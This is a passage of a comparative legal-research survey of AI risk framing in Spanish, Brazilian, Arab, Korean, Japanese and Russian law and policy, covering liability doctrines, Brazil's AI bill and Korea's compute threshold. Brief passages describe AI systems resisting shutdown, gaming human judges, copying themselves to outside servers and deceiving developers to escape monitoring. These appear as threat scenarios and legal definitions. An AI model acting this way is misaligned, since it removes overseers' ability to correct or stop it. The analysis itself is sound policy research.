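The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) was founded in February 2023 to advise Spanish-speaking countries on global catastrophes. Its *Gestión de riesgos de la inteligencia artificial en España* (2023) separates "adversarial" risks, where a person, a state or an AI system directly causes the harm, from "structural" risks, such as mass unemployment, that come from using AI on a large scale.

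ORCG explains in more detail than Soriano Arnanz why a system might turn against its makers. Developers may reward the wrong thing. For example, a model trained to give correct answers may instead learn to give answers that its human judges believe are correct. A system may also behave well in training but badly in new surroundings. Finally, a system could have a reason to resist being switched off, because almost any goal is easier to reach if it keeps running.

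The evidence is suggestive at best. In an OpenAI experiment, AI players in a game of hide-and-seek learned to take control of blocks and ramps, although nobody directly rewarded them for it. But blocks are useful for hiding, and the players had no off switch to defend. In another case, researchers used a model to generate 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours. This shows that AI can help design chemical weapons, but someone would still have to make them.

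The 2023 Spanish report's nine recommendations include using training compute to identify the most capable models, outside audits, a database of incidents, emergency plans for withdrawing harmful products, and bringing foundation models under the AI Act. Spain was then about to chair the Council of the EU for the last stage of negotiations. The final Act does have a compute threshold and duties for general-purpose models, but others had asked for similar rules, so the similarity doesn't prove that the report led to them. ORCG's *Retrospective of our contribution to the EU AI Act* calls the Act an important first step. The Act excludes military AI, which the 2023 report said governments should address.

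ORCG's *América Latina y la gestión de riesgos catastróficos globales* extends the programme to Latin America and covers AI, biological risks and a sudden loss of sunlight, as after a nuclear war. ORCG is a small policy organisation that reports on its activities on the Effective Altruism Forum, where catastrophic risk is a standard subject. Its publications make the arguments available in Spanish, but they are policy writing, so a sample of law journals would not include them.

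### A chief justice on the "singularity"

Barroso was president of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court when he and Mello, a law professor who worked at the court, wrote about AI. They devote separate headings to six risks: lost jobs, military use, disinformation, invasion of privacy, discrimination and copyright. They then discuss a "last concern", the singularity, in which computers acquire consciousness and a will of their own and come to dominate humanity. Neither the abstract nor the table of contents mentions the singularity, so a coder who read only those would record the risk as absent.

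Barroso and Mello define the singularity in two ways. In the main text it requires consciousness, but in a footnote they say only that AI might teach itself superhuman intelligence and become uncontrollable. The footnote is closer to what negotiators mean by loss of control. Barroso and Mello note that many scientists doubt the singularity will happen, but write that it would put the future of civilisation at stake, and they want national and international safety protocols to reduce the risk. They also repeat the historian Yuval Noah Harari's account of a 2022 survey, in which half of about 700 AI researchers put the danger at 10 percent or more. This is enough to code the article as arguing that the risk is serious, though the discussion takes up only a few paragraphs.

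Their advice on regulation partly conflicts with this concern. They warn that heavy liability could discourage innovation and that excessive rules could protect large companies from competition. They also report a widespread view that regulation should focus on results and leave research alone. This approach would leave the same gap as the research exemption in the 2024 Chinese draft law. Their summary of the EU's AI Act gives three risk levels and omits the separate rules on systemic risk. In the Spanish version, the footnote on high-risk systems mistakenly repeats the examples of prohibited ones.

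### Brazil's bill and its neighbours

Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023, isn't yet law. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, after senators proposed almost 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato (2024). A committee of the Chamber of Deputies held 12 hearings between May and September 2025. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026) reported that the rapporteur hadn't finished his report and that Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate first. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported in July that the vote would wait until after the October elections. On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro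 de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

The Senate's version sorts AI by its effect on human life and fundamental rights, after a preliminary assessment by the developer or user.

| Category | Examples | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive risk | Social scoring by the state, predicting crimes from personality traits, autonomous weapons | Prohibition |
| High risk | Recruitment, admission to education, medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles | Impact assessment, human oversight, measures against bias |
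| Other systems | Uses outside both lists | Lighter general duties |

The bill's exemption for systems used only for national defence weakens its ban on autonomous weapons. The bill also exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. Developers of general-purpose and generative AI would have to assess systemic risk, but the Senate defined this risk in terms of effects on fundamental rights. A treaty drafter could build on that duty but would need to add an explicit reference to loss of control or weapons.

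The civil-liability frame became weaker in the Senate. The original bill made suppliers and operators of high-risk AI liable without fault. Under the Senate's version, judges apply the existing Consumer Defence Code and Civil Code, and consider how autonomous and risky the system is. A narrower bill on consumers' rights is also moving through the Chamber. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), it provides for audits against discrimination and a right to human review of automated decisions.

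Peru adopted an AI law in 2023, mainly to promote the technology. Chile's government proposed a bill in 2024 with four risk levels much like the EU's.

Some critics think fear is driving such laws. López Blanco wrote his "survival manual" to calm the panic he sees around AI, and argues that a national law in Uruguay, Spain or Argentina can do little more than educate people or set an example. He chairs the digitalisation committee of the Spanish Chamber of Commerce, which represents companies that would have to comply with AI rules. Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026), a São Paulo business newspaper, objects that Brazil's bill promises predictability but could produce the opposite. Lawyers without that commercial interest share some of these concerns. IAB's *Parecer*, an opinion from the Brazilian lawyers' institute, supports a law but warns against legislating on what people don't yet understand.

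The Brazilian process has lasted more than three years and given industry many chances to object, so "panic" describes it poorly. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) lists the software companies' association and the founder of an AI start-up among the guests at a Senate hearing on the risk categories. The bill also lists mostly present uses, such as recruitment and medical diagnosis, that involve no prediction about superintelligence.

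## Reading Arabic: fault, legal personality and state responsibility

Most Arab civil codes borrow from French law, so lawyers who write in Arabic often ask, like their Spanish and Latin American colleagues, whether AI is a dangerous thing whose keeper must pay for the harm it does. Some want compulsory insurance or a limited legal personality for AI. An article from Benghazi, Libya, examines when a state is responsible for damage that AI causes in another country.

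### Finding and reading the articles

The Egyptian Knowledge Bank hosts many Egyptian university journals, IASJ (Iraqi Academic Scientific Journals) covers Iraq, and ASJP (Algerian Scientific Journal Platform) covers Algeria. Articles from other countries may appear only on a university's own website. The platform's country does not reliably show which country's law an author discusses. For example, Al-Otaibi, a Kuwaiti lawyer, published *The legal framework for criminal liability for artificial intelligence crimes* on the Egyptian platform. The works discussed here are selected examples, not a random sample.

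Search results mix theses with reviewed articles. Journal indexes help to separate them. Scopus and the Directory of Open Access Journals both list the An-Najah University Journal for Law and Economics, from Nablus, and Arcif ranks Arabic journals by quartile. Length is a less reliable sign. Al-Otaibi's study appeared in a journal but resembles a doctoral thesis, with more than 340,000 characters, a plan divided into chapters and a list of independent and dependent variables.

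The biggest obstacle is the text that software extracts from Arabic PDFs.

- In Al-Otaibi's study, a stray Cyrillic character appears inside many Arabic words, so an exact search for الذكاء الاصطناعي ("artificial intelligence") misses most of the places where it occurs.
- *Civil Liability for the Act of Artificial Intelligence in the Saudi Law* (2024) comes out as isolated letters and fragments, and only its English title is searchable.
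- An Iraqi article from 2026 loses the letter *ha* at the end of words, which turns فقه ("jurisprudence") into فق. Its year also becomes 6202.

A researcher can avoid some of these errors by running text recognition on images of the pages. Spelling also varies. "Responsibility" can be المسؤولية or, often in Egypt, المسئولية, and many authors leave the *hamza* sign off the first letter of أضرار ("damage").

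A paper's Arabic and English abstracts may not match. Al-Otaibi's Arabic abstract includes South Korea among the legal systems compared, while the English one lists the United States instead.

### From fault to custody

Suppose a shop in Baghdad uses a delivery robot that learns from its trips. The robot learns to save time by cutting across a pavement, which nobody programmed it to do, and it knocks a man down and breaks his arm.

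Al-Sammak (2026), who teaches law at the University of Babylon in Iraq, explains the difficulty in *المسؤولية المدنية عن أضرار تقنيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* ("Civil liability for damage caused by AI technologies"). The general rule requires the man to prove fault, damage and a causal link between them. The damage is obvious. To prove fault, he could try to show that a programmer left a flaw in the code, that the producer released the robot before finishing its safety tests, or that a user neglected an update, but perhaps none of them did anything wrong.

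Causation is even harder to prove. Even the robot's designers may be unable to explain why it chose that route. They could also argue that the robot's learning was a "foreign cause", an outside event that breaks the link between their conduct and the injury. Al-Sammak therefore thinks a claim based on fault would usually fail.

The next option is liability for things in one's custody (*hirasa*, حراسة). The keeper is whoever has actual power to use, supervise and direct the thing, and the victim doesn't have to prove that the keeper was careless. Al-Sammak considers this the closest fit in existing law, but doubts that anyone has such power over an autonomous system. The robot chooses its own route and may act too fast for anyone to intervene. Control is also divided, because the shop has the machine while the manufacturer controls its software. She proposes a concept of "digital custody",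 based on supervision of the software.

In *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence Damages*, Musleh and Al-maamari, an Iraqi and a Jordan-based scholar, would define the keeper of a system as whoever had practical control of it when the damage occurred, even if someone else owned it. Their example is a stolen robot. The idea comes from the French Franck ruling of 1941, which held that the owner of a stolen car was no longer its keeper.

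The test works less well when a system escapes by itself. A thief who steals a robot takes over control from its owner, but if an AI agent copies itself to where nobody has practical control of it, there may be no keeper to sue. The Indonesian rule on escaped animals would deal with this better, because the owner remains liable.

The codes also differ on how a keeper can avoid paying. Under Article 231 of the Iraqi Civil Code, a keeper need only prove sufficient precautions, while Article 178 of the Egyptian code requires proof of a foreign cause. Al-Sammak wants to limit AI keepers to the foreign-cause defence, which would bring Iraqi law closer to Egypt's. Her reform would help the man with the broken arm only if the statute also provided that a system's own learning is not a foreign cause. Otherwise the shop could use the same argument as the designers.

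Both articles discuss the European Union's draft AI Liability Directive as a way to make proof easier, since it would have let a court presume causation in some cases. Musleh and Al-maamari date the draft to 2020, but the European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

Other citations by Musleh and Al-maamari need checking. They cite the Franck ruling using the reference for an American railway case, *New York, Chicago & St. Louis Railroad Co. v. Frank*, which the US Supreme Court decided six days later. They also describe two court judgments on AI, one American and one Saudi, without references that would let readers find them.

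### Insurance, funds and limited personality

Since victims may be unable to prove their case, both articles favour liability without fault for high-risk systems, backed by compulsory insurance. Under Al-Sammak's scheme, an autonomous system, like a car, could not operate without a valid policy, and the victim could claim directly from the insurer. A fund financed by fees on large AI companies would pay when a system had no known keeper or no insurance.

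Musleh and Al-maamari suggest the American vaccine injury programme as a model for a fund to cover AI damage. A small tax on every dose finances that programme, and a fee on the use of AI could finance the fund. They recognise that a fund responsible for all AI damage could go bankrupt.

This is a serious limitation for large-scale harm. Suppose 10,000 robots each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an injury in a year. If the accidents are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims. But if all the robots receive the same faulty update, there could be thousands of claims in a day. Insurance based on the average year wouldn't cover them.

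Al-Sammak also considers legal personality. Supporters argue that an AI system could own money, from insurance or its own earnings, and pay victims from it. Opponents make the familiar objection that AI has no awareness or will, and they also fear that manufacturers could shift the blame to a robot with few assets. This dispute is mainly about compensation, as in Indonesia, while the Chinese one is about robot offenders.

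She rejects full personality but proposes a "hybrid" status whose only effect would be to let an AI system be a party to insurance contracts. It is hard to see what this would add, since a car can be insured without being a party to the policy, and her scheme already lets the victim claim from the insurer.

Her proposal for a public register is more useful. The register would name a legally responsible owner for each autonomous system, as ship registers do for ships. The authorities would then know whom to contact if a system caused damage after leaving its owner's control, though unregistered copies would remain a problem.

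Musleh and Al-maamari are less consistent. They first say that today's AI isn't independent enough to be more than a thing, then argue that the law should recognise it in the same way as a company. They end by recommending caution and a gradual legal framework, which is the position a coder should record.

Their abstract recommends an independent supervisory authority and a general standard of due diligence, but the article's seven listed recommendations include neither and are mostly about insurance, funds and liability rules.

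### Iraqi, Yemeni and Kuwaiti approaches

In *Legal Challenges for Yemeni Legislators in Employing Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*, the Yemeni scholars Al-Showaiter and Al-Afiri start from a different problem. In their abstract, they name privacy violations, bias and weak accountability as the risks of AI in universities. The table compares their approach with those of Al-Sammak and Al-Otaibi.

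| | Al-Sammak, Iraq | Al-Showaiter and Al-Afiri, Yemen | Al-Otaibi, Kuwait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Victims who can't prove their case | Privacy, bias and accountability | Crimes without a clear offender |
| Main remedy | Liability without fault, insurance, a fund | Yemeni legislation and cross-border rules | Specialised criminal legislation |
| Legal personality | For insurance contracts only | Not raised in the abstract | Considered as a possible solution |

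Al-Showaiter and Al-Afiri disagree with Al-Sammak most clearly about whether AI should be regulated nationally or internationally. They compare AI to aviation and international trade, which no country can regulate alone. Al-Sammak recognises that AI crosses borders, but the insurance, fund and register she proposes are all national. An Iraqi register would be little help against a foreign model that people in Iraq use over the internet.

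Al-Sammak and Al-Otaibi also differ on fault. Al-Sammak can drop the fault requirement for high-risk systems because she wants to compensate victims, whereas Al-Otaibi is concerned with punishment. Since an AI system has no criminal intent, Al-Otaibi asks whether its developer, operator or user should be held responsible instead, and wants new legislation that respects the constitutional principles of criminal justice. A rule that imprisoned programmers without proof of fault would be hard to reconcile with those principles.

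Yemeni publications frame AI risk in more than one way. Al-Abdali (2025), in *أثر الذكاء الاصطناعي على الحقوق والحريات الدستورية وضوابطه* ("The effect of AI on constitutional rights and freedoms, and its limits"), writes that AI gives people new ways to exercise their rights but could undermine those rights on a wide scale. *The Legal Basis of Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Al-Mazrouei, Samudin and colleagues, 2026), published in a journal at Thamar University in Yemen, returns to compensation. It examines a "human proxy" theory because AI has no legal personality of its own.

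Work on criminal liability often concerns vehicles. In *مركبات الذكاء الاصطناعي* ("AI vehicles"), Al-Hiti, a criminal lawyer at the University of Bahrain, locates the liability problem at the car industry's two highest levels of automation. At both levels the car doesn't rely on a human driver to take over, though at the lower one it can drive itself only under certain conditions.

An Iraqi article, *الفراغ التشريعي في تنظيم المسؤولية القانونية عن تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي* ("The legislative gap in regulating legal liability for AI applications"), examines whether judges can fill gaps in civil and criminal law. They have far more freedom in civil cases. If no text applies, the Iraqi Civil Code requires them to turn to custom, then the principles of Islamic law, then equity. A criminal court can't create an offence this way, because there is no crime without a statute.

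### Guarantee for damage in Islamic jurisprudence

Islamic jurisprudence also shapes some of the codes directly. Musleh and Al-maamari quote Article 256 of the Jordanian Civil Code, under which anyone who harms another must compensate for the damage, even a person without discernment, such as a small child. This duty, called *daman* (ضمان), doesn't depend on awareness, but it is harder to apply to an AI program than to a child because a program can't own property from which to pay.

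A person would have to bear the duty, and under Article 257 their liability depends on how they caused the harm. Someone who causes harm directly must always pay, while someone who causes it indirectly must pay only if they acted wrongfully or deliberately, or if their act was of a kind that leads to such harm. The robot's developer would probably count as an indirect cause, so a Jordanian victim might still have to prove one of these conditions as well as the injury.

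A second idea is the maxim *al-ghunm bi-l-ghurm* (الغنم بالغرم), which means that whoever takes the benefit bears the loss. Musleh and Al-maamari use it to justify liability without fault. It leads to much the same result as the Latin American doctrine of created risk, so lawyers from both traditions could support a clause making companies that profit from AI pay for the damage it causes.

Both ideas concern payment. Islamic jurisprudence has a maxim for prevention, *la darar wa-la dirar* (لا ضرر ولا ضرار), roughly "no harm and no returning of harm". None of the three articles uses it (Al-Sammak's, Musleh and Al-maamari's, and the one from Benghazi). A negotiator could still cite it when explaining to Arab jurists why a company should have to test a system before release.

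### State responsibility for damage by AI

The Benghazi article is *المسؤولية الدولية عن الأضرار الناجمة عن تقنيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* ("International responsibility for damage caused by AI technologies") by Al-Qabaili (2025), who teaches international law there. Al-Qabaili considers three grounds on which one state might have to compensate another.

Fault is the weakest of these grounds in practice, because the injured state would have to prove it and may not understand the technology well enough to do so. A wrongful act is easier to establish when a state's own forces use an autonomous weapon illegally. But a wrongful act requires a breach of an international obligation, so a state that broke no rule would owe nothing on this ground.

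Al-Qabaili prefers liability for risk, under which a state that carries out an exceptionally dangerous activity would pay for serious damage abroad even if the activity was lawful. The argument rests on the same maxim about benefit and loss, applied here to states. Al-Qabaili weakens it by listing an "internationally wrongful" event among the conditions for this kind of liability, which would bring back the requirement of wrongfulness that liability for risk is supposed to remove.

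The article recommends a comprehensive treaty with absolute liability for the states or entities that use AI, and compares it to existing treaties on nuclear damage and "judicial activities". "Judicial" is almost certainly a misprint for "space", since the Arabic words (القضائية and الفضائية, respectively) differ by a single dot.

Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the ground, even if the state has lost control of the object. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later agreed to pay Canada C$3 million. The nuclear treaties instead make the operator of the power plant liable, usually up to a limit and with compulsory insurance. Al-Qabaili doesn't choose between the two models.

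The choice would matter if people lost control of an AI system. Suppose a company in one country trains an AI agent, which copies itself to computers in a second country and shuts down the electricity grid of a third. Al-Qabaili's rule applies to those who "use" the technology, and by then perhaps nobody is using the agent. Under a rule based on the space convention, the state where the company trained or released the agent could be liable, whoever controls it later. That rule would also avoid the control tests from the law of state responsibility, under which losing control could reduce a state's liability.

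Al-Qabaili discusses large-scale harm mainly as a matter of war. The article describes an arms race among the United States, Russia and China, drone swarms, and autonomous weapons that can't tell civilians from fighters. Al-Qabaili warns that a technical fault could make such a weapon kill far more civilians than the military advantage would justify, and also warns of damage across borders and threats to international peace. The article does not consider AI-assisted biological weapons, the collapse of society or human extinction.

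Al-Qabaili would rather hold individuals criminally responsible than punish the state as a whole. Sovereignty makes it practically impossible to punish a state, and blaming the state might let the real offenders escape.

Al-Qabaili recommends a mandatory standard of meaningful human supervision and intervention for "all" AI systems, which could apply well beyond weapons. The stated purpose is to keep life-and-death decisions from passing entirely to machines. The concern is mainly weak human oversight, but a treaty clause based on the recommendation could require that people remain able to stop a system.

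### Terms for severe risk

The full texts of Al-Qabaili, Al-Sammak, and Musleh and Al-maamari do not mention existential risk or use the usual Arabic expressions for it, خطر وجودي and تهديد وجودي.

A search for *al-dhaka' al-fa'iq* (الذكاء الفائق), a common Arabic term for superintelligence, gives a false match. Musleh and Al-maamari use the term for unusually clever people. They argue that the civil codes measure fault by the conduct of a person of average intelligence and don't regulate high intelligence.

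Loss of control is harder to code because all three articles discuss a lack of control without using the fixed expressions فقدان السيطرة or الخروج عن السيطرة.

| Article | What it says about control | Suggested level for loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Sammak | Keepers lack real control over autonomous systems | Mentioned |
| Musleh and Al-maamari | AI "cannot be controlled", in one sentence on liability | Mentioned |
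| Al-Qabaili | Some AI activities carry risks that nobody can restrain | Mentioned |

One of the relevant passages in Al-Qabaili's article misprints السيطرة ("control") as السير ("walking"), so a search for the correct word would miss it. A wider search for السيطرة would find the other two articles, but also many that use the word only for a company's control over its product.

Two of the articles also contain reassuring claims. Al-Sammak writes that the autonomy of AI is never absolute, since it runs on algorithms that people designed. A system that resists shutdown also runs on such algorithms. In a passage on contracts, Musleh and Al-maamari find it inconceivable that an AI agent would exceed its authority, deceive its principal or take the principal's money. This contradicts their premise that AI makes decisions nobody ordered, and current agents do sometimes act outside their instructions.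 Neither claim is a considered argument against loss of control, so "mentioned" still seems the fairest code.

None of these three articles mentions existential risk, but even if they were a random sample, up to 63 percent of the literature could still mention it, by the same calculation as for the sample of 60.

### Saudi, Emirati and Egyptian policy

Government documents in the region cover a wider range of harms than the liability articles do. The Saudi Data and AI Authority's 2023 AI ethics principles sort systems into four risk levels, much like the EU's. The prohibited level covers threats to people's safety, livelihoods and rights, such as social profiling and the exploitation of children. The 2024 Emirati charter on AI includes algorithmic bias, privacy and safety among its concerns and calls for human oversight.

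Egypt's 2023 charter for responsible AI comes nearest to addressing loss of control. Besides fairness, transparency and security, it requires that people make the final decisions and be able to modify, stop or retire a system. A delegation could cite this as an Arab precedent for a duty to ensure that AI can be stopped, although the charter has no penalties. Al-Qabaili goes further and wants the United Nations and regional organisations to draft binding rules. For Arab states, the obvious regional organisation is the Arab League.

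## Reading Japanese, Korean, Russian, French and German

Most of the Indonesian, Latin American and Arab writers discussed so far live in countries with no binding AI statute and few companies that train large models. They may leave out loss of control simply because it doesn't come up in their countries' law or industry. Lawyers in the countries covered in this section have more reason to write about severe risk. South Korea and Japan have AI statutes and strong research, Russia has its own developers, and the EU's rules on systemic risk apply directly in France and Germany.

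The works below are a handful of selected examples for each language, and several of the codes are based only on abstracts or summaries. Free databases also give a skewed picture. J-STAGE (Japan), KCI (South Korea), CyberLeninka (Russia) and HAL (France) are open to anyone, but many of the standard French and German legal commentaries require a subscription, so a free search turns up more slides, theses and policy notes.

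The search terms in the table are ordinary translations that a researcher should test first.

| Language | Loss of control | Safety and security | Known problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 制御不能, 制御の喪失 | 安全性, セキュリティ | Some results are translations of Chinese articles |
| Korean | 통제력 상실, 통제 상실 | 안전, 보안 | 안전 also covers ordinary public safety |
| Russian | потеря контроля, утрата контроля | безопасность for both | State security uses the same noun |
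| French | perte de contrôle | sûreté, sécurité | *Sécurité* can mean either |
| German | Kontrollverlust | Sicherheit for both | Often refers to personal data |

### South Korea's threshold of 10^26 operations

South Korea's AI Basic Act (인공지능기본법) took effect in January 2026. Its chapter on technology and industry has 17 articles and its chapter on ethics and trust has 10, according to the list published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). Yang Seung-yeop (양승엽, 2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* ("Korea's AI Basic Act and its limits in social security"), describes the Act as a mixture of a European model based on fundamental rights and an American one based on industry, with rather more weight on industry.

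Article 31 of the Act requires transparency, such as telling users in advance that a product uses generative AI. Articles 33 to 35 cover "high-impact AI", a category defined by how the AI is used, like the EU's high-risk tier. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the category includes software that assesses school pupils, and the government can add other areas by decree. *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a draft notice that would require operators to manage risks, plan how to explain the AI, protect users, keep records and ensure human oversight.

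Article 32 contains separate safety duties, which depend on the AI's size and technology as well as its possible effects. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), an industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, sets out the conditions in a 2026 submission to the science ministry. The duties apply only if

- training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations in total;
- the AI uses the most advanced technology;
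- it risks broad and serious effects on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

The company must then identify, assess and reduce risks over the AI's whole life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry.

This threshold is ten times the EU's. For ordinary language models, engineers estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

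C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

That is enough for the EU to presume high-impact capabilities, but not for Article 32 to apply.

The most detailed criticism of the threshold comes from ITIF, an American think tank, rather than from the law faculties. Its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) treats compute as a poor predictor of risk. In the Korean version, Kim and Omaar argue that the threshold, the labelling duties and the high-impact category will probably produce paperwork without making companies more accountable.

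They are right that compute measures a model's size, not its danger. A small model trained on biological data could help someone make a weapon while staying far below 10^26, and engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. But a regulator can estimate compute before a model is finished, while dangerous abilities show up only in tests, so a threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models to test first. A more serious weakness is that a model must meet all three Korean conditions. The European Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below its threshold, but Article 32 does not let the Korean ministry do this.

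BSA has a different complaint, about companies that modify a model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a hospital-software company trains it further with another 2 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Under the ministry's draft notice, the hospital-software company could take on all the duties, including assessing risks from training it had no part in, while the original developer would have none. BSA wants each company to answer only for risks it can know about and control. That would be fairer, but unless the original developer also had some duty, nobody would have to examine the original training, which produced most of the model's abilities.

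### Which incidents Korean companies would report

The same draft notice would make companies report an AI safety incident within 24 hours of learning about it, describe their first response within seven days of that report, and explain the outcome within 15. According to Baker Botts, an earlier draft gave companies seven days after a serious incident to report it. An incident means that a risk to life, physical safety or fundamental rights has materialised, or that public safety has been seriously harmed.

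BSA points out that the rights in the Korean constitution include equality, privacy, free expression and property, so a chatbot's false statement about someone might count. It warns that companies could react by assessing fewer risks. BSA would limit reports to confirmed cases of death, serious injury or major damage to property.

This would leave out a near miss, such as an AI agent copying itself to an outside server and engineers deleting the copy an hour later, without any deaths or property damage. The ministry's own draft might not cover that case either. But California's law on frontier AI, which BSA summarises in a footnote, includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. BSA uses the Korean words for loss of control (통제력 상실) only in that footnote, to describe another part of the California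 definition. A treaty drafter who wants early warnings would need something like California's wording on deception.

Korean writers also use "AI safety" in a wider sense. Kim Yun-myung (김윤명, 2024), in *AI 안전을 위한 규제와 거버넌스* ("Regulation and governance for AI safety"), treats it as the policy goal of protecting citizens from any harm from developing or using AI. Kim's main remedies are transparency, liability without fault and a reversed burden of proof. Jeong Seon-hwa (정선화, 2024), a policy researcher at the state research institute ETRI, uses the term more narrowly. *AGI 안전 및 거버넌스 관행에 관한 국내외 전문가 인식 비교* compares Korean and foreign experts' views on the safety of artificial general intelligence. In the questionnaire, experts say which of five dangers most threatens human survival, then answer questions about 50 company practices, such as pausing the training of dangerous models and checking for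 dangerous capabilities.

| Work | Harm | Responsible party | Remedy | Level for severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Any danger to the public from AI | Those who develop or supply AI | Transparency, liability without fault | Absent from the abstract |
| BSA | Death, serious injury, major property damage | Each company, for risks it can control | Narrower incident reports, clearer duties | Mentioned |
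| Jeong | Threats to human survival, among others | AI companies | Company safety practices | At least mentioned |

The clearest treatment of severe risk is again in policy research. A possible exception is *인공지능법의 비전과 쟁점* (2024) ("The vision and issues of AI law"), a law journal article with "friendly AI" among its keywords. Writers in English have long used that phrase for a superintelligence with good intentions, so a coder should read the full text. A search for 통제력 상실 ("loss of control") alone could miss the article.

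Other critics think the Act does too little for human rights. Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, reports complaints that the decree implementing the Act would leave AI "effectively unregulated". So not everyone who calls for stronger rules in Korea has frontier AI in mind.

### Japan's statute without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act is much shorter. According to One Asia Lawyers (2026), in *日本のAI法制* ("Japan's AI legislation"), it has 28 articles and no penalties, and only Article 7 really addresses companies. The government's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* states that companies "shall cooperate" with public measures and that Japan aims to be the friendliest country for developing and using AI.

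The Act passed quickly. Fukuoka Shinnosuke (福岡真之介, 2025), in *AI新法を読み解く* ("Reading the new AI law"), records that the government set up a study group in August 2024. The group submitted its interim report (*中間とりまとめ*, 2025) on 4 February 2025, and the cabinet sent the bill to parliament 24 days later. Parliament passed it in May. Brazil's bill, which would impose stricter duties, has taken more than three years so far.

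Fukuoka reports that the government gave two reasons for the bill: Japan was falling behind in developing and using AI, and the public was growing uneasy about it. The first reason reverses the usual framing by treating too little AI as the harm and promotion as the remedy. Nakayama Keita (中山敬太, 2025), in *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題* ("Trends and basic problems in Japan's science and technology law on AI"), likewise describes the Act as both a response to worries about risk and an attempt to increase research and use. Neither Fukuoka nor Nakayama mentions catastrophe or loss of control when explaining the Act's purpose.

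The harms the Act lists, in Article 3, are crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, which it attributes to improper purposes or methods. Article 16 lets the government study cases in which AI has violated people's rights, then give companies guidance and advice. If a Tokyo laboratory found that its model resisted shutdown, officials could ask questions and recommend a pause, but the Act would not empower them to order one.

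One Asia Lawyers warns companies not to ignore the subject. The government issued guidelines under Article 13 in December 2025 and updated its AI guidelines for business in March 2026, filling in what the statute leaves out. In July 2026 the cabinet promised to keep the whole system under "active and constant" review, so the lack of penalties may not be permanent.

*Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (Yoshinaga 2025), written in English, argues that combining guidance with hard law suits Japan's legal and cultural context. The argument is plausible for companies that care about their standing with officials and customers, but weaker for a foreign developer with little business in Japan, and it is hard to test for a danger that has not yet occurred. Yoshinaga also points out that Japan, as chair of the G7 in 2023, launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced principles for organisations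 that develop advanced AI. The accompanying code of conduct covers weapons as well as models that copy themselves. A Japanese delegation could therefore support a clause on loss of control that goes well beyond Japan's own statute.

### AI as a criminal's tool in Russian writing

Russian criminal lawyers mostly write about what people do with AI. Idrisov (Идрисов, 2025), of Samara University, examines criminal prohibitions as a way to combat cybercrime and the criminal use of AI. Kobrisev and Novikova (Кобрисев, Новикова, 2026), in *Киберпреступления и использование искусственного интеллекта* ("Cybercrime and the use of AI"), also treat AI as part of cybercrime, and note that it can evaluate content as well as generate it. A fraudster could, for example, use AI to pick the most convincing of a hundred fake messages.

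In both works the harm is crime, the responsible party is the human offender and the natural remedy is criminal law. This frame suits catastrophic misuse quite well, because a terrorist who gets help from a chatbot is an offender, but it doesn't suit loss of control, where there may be no human offender to prosecute. The Chinese scholars who wanted to punish robots tried to fill that gap by treating the machine as the offender.

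Criminology, the study of why crime occurs, allows a broader view. In a conference abstract, Bondareva-Bityay (Бондарева-Битяй, 2025), a law student in Vladimir, calls AI a "criminogenic factor", meaning a condition that produces crime. A student's abstract is weak evidence of what Russian lawyers think. *Влияние искусственного интеллекта на общественные отношения* ("The influence of AI on social relations"), from the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, also takes a criminological view. If AI makes crime more likely in general, a state has reason to regulate developers as well as punish users.

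*Социальная обусловленность уголовно-правовой охраны общественных отношений, связанных с искусственным интеллектом*, published in a law journal of the same university, examines whether society needs criminal law to protect relations connected with AI. Its bibliography includes an English-language overview of the malicious use and abuse of AI, so Russian criminal lawyers have access to the international literature on misuse.

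Outside criminal law, the abstract of *Theoretical and legal analysis of the risks of introducing technologies* (2025), from Tomsk State University's law journal, lists lost jobs and disappearing professions, hacking, monopolies, discrimination, "etc." Because the list is open-ended, a coder would have to read the article to rule out that it discusses severe risk.

State security and technological sovereignty, meaning independence from foreign technology, are prominent in Russian policy. The government made sovereignty a central aim of its 2023 concept for technological development, but the word appears in none of these titles. A researcher studying how Russian scholars connect AI with sovereignty should search policy and security journals for технологический суверенитет and keep the results separate from the criminal law literature. Six works, some very short, aren't enough to show how often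 Russian lawyers discuss loss of control.

### Robot personality and liability in France and Germany

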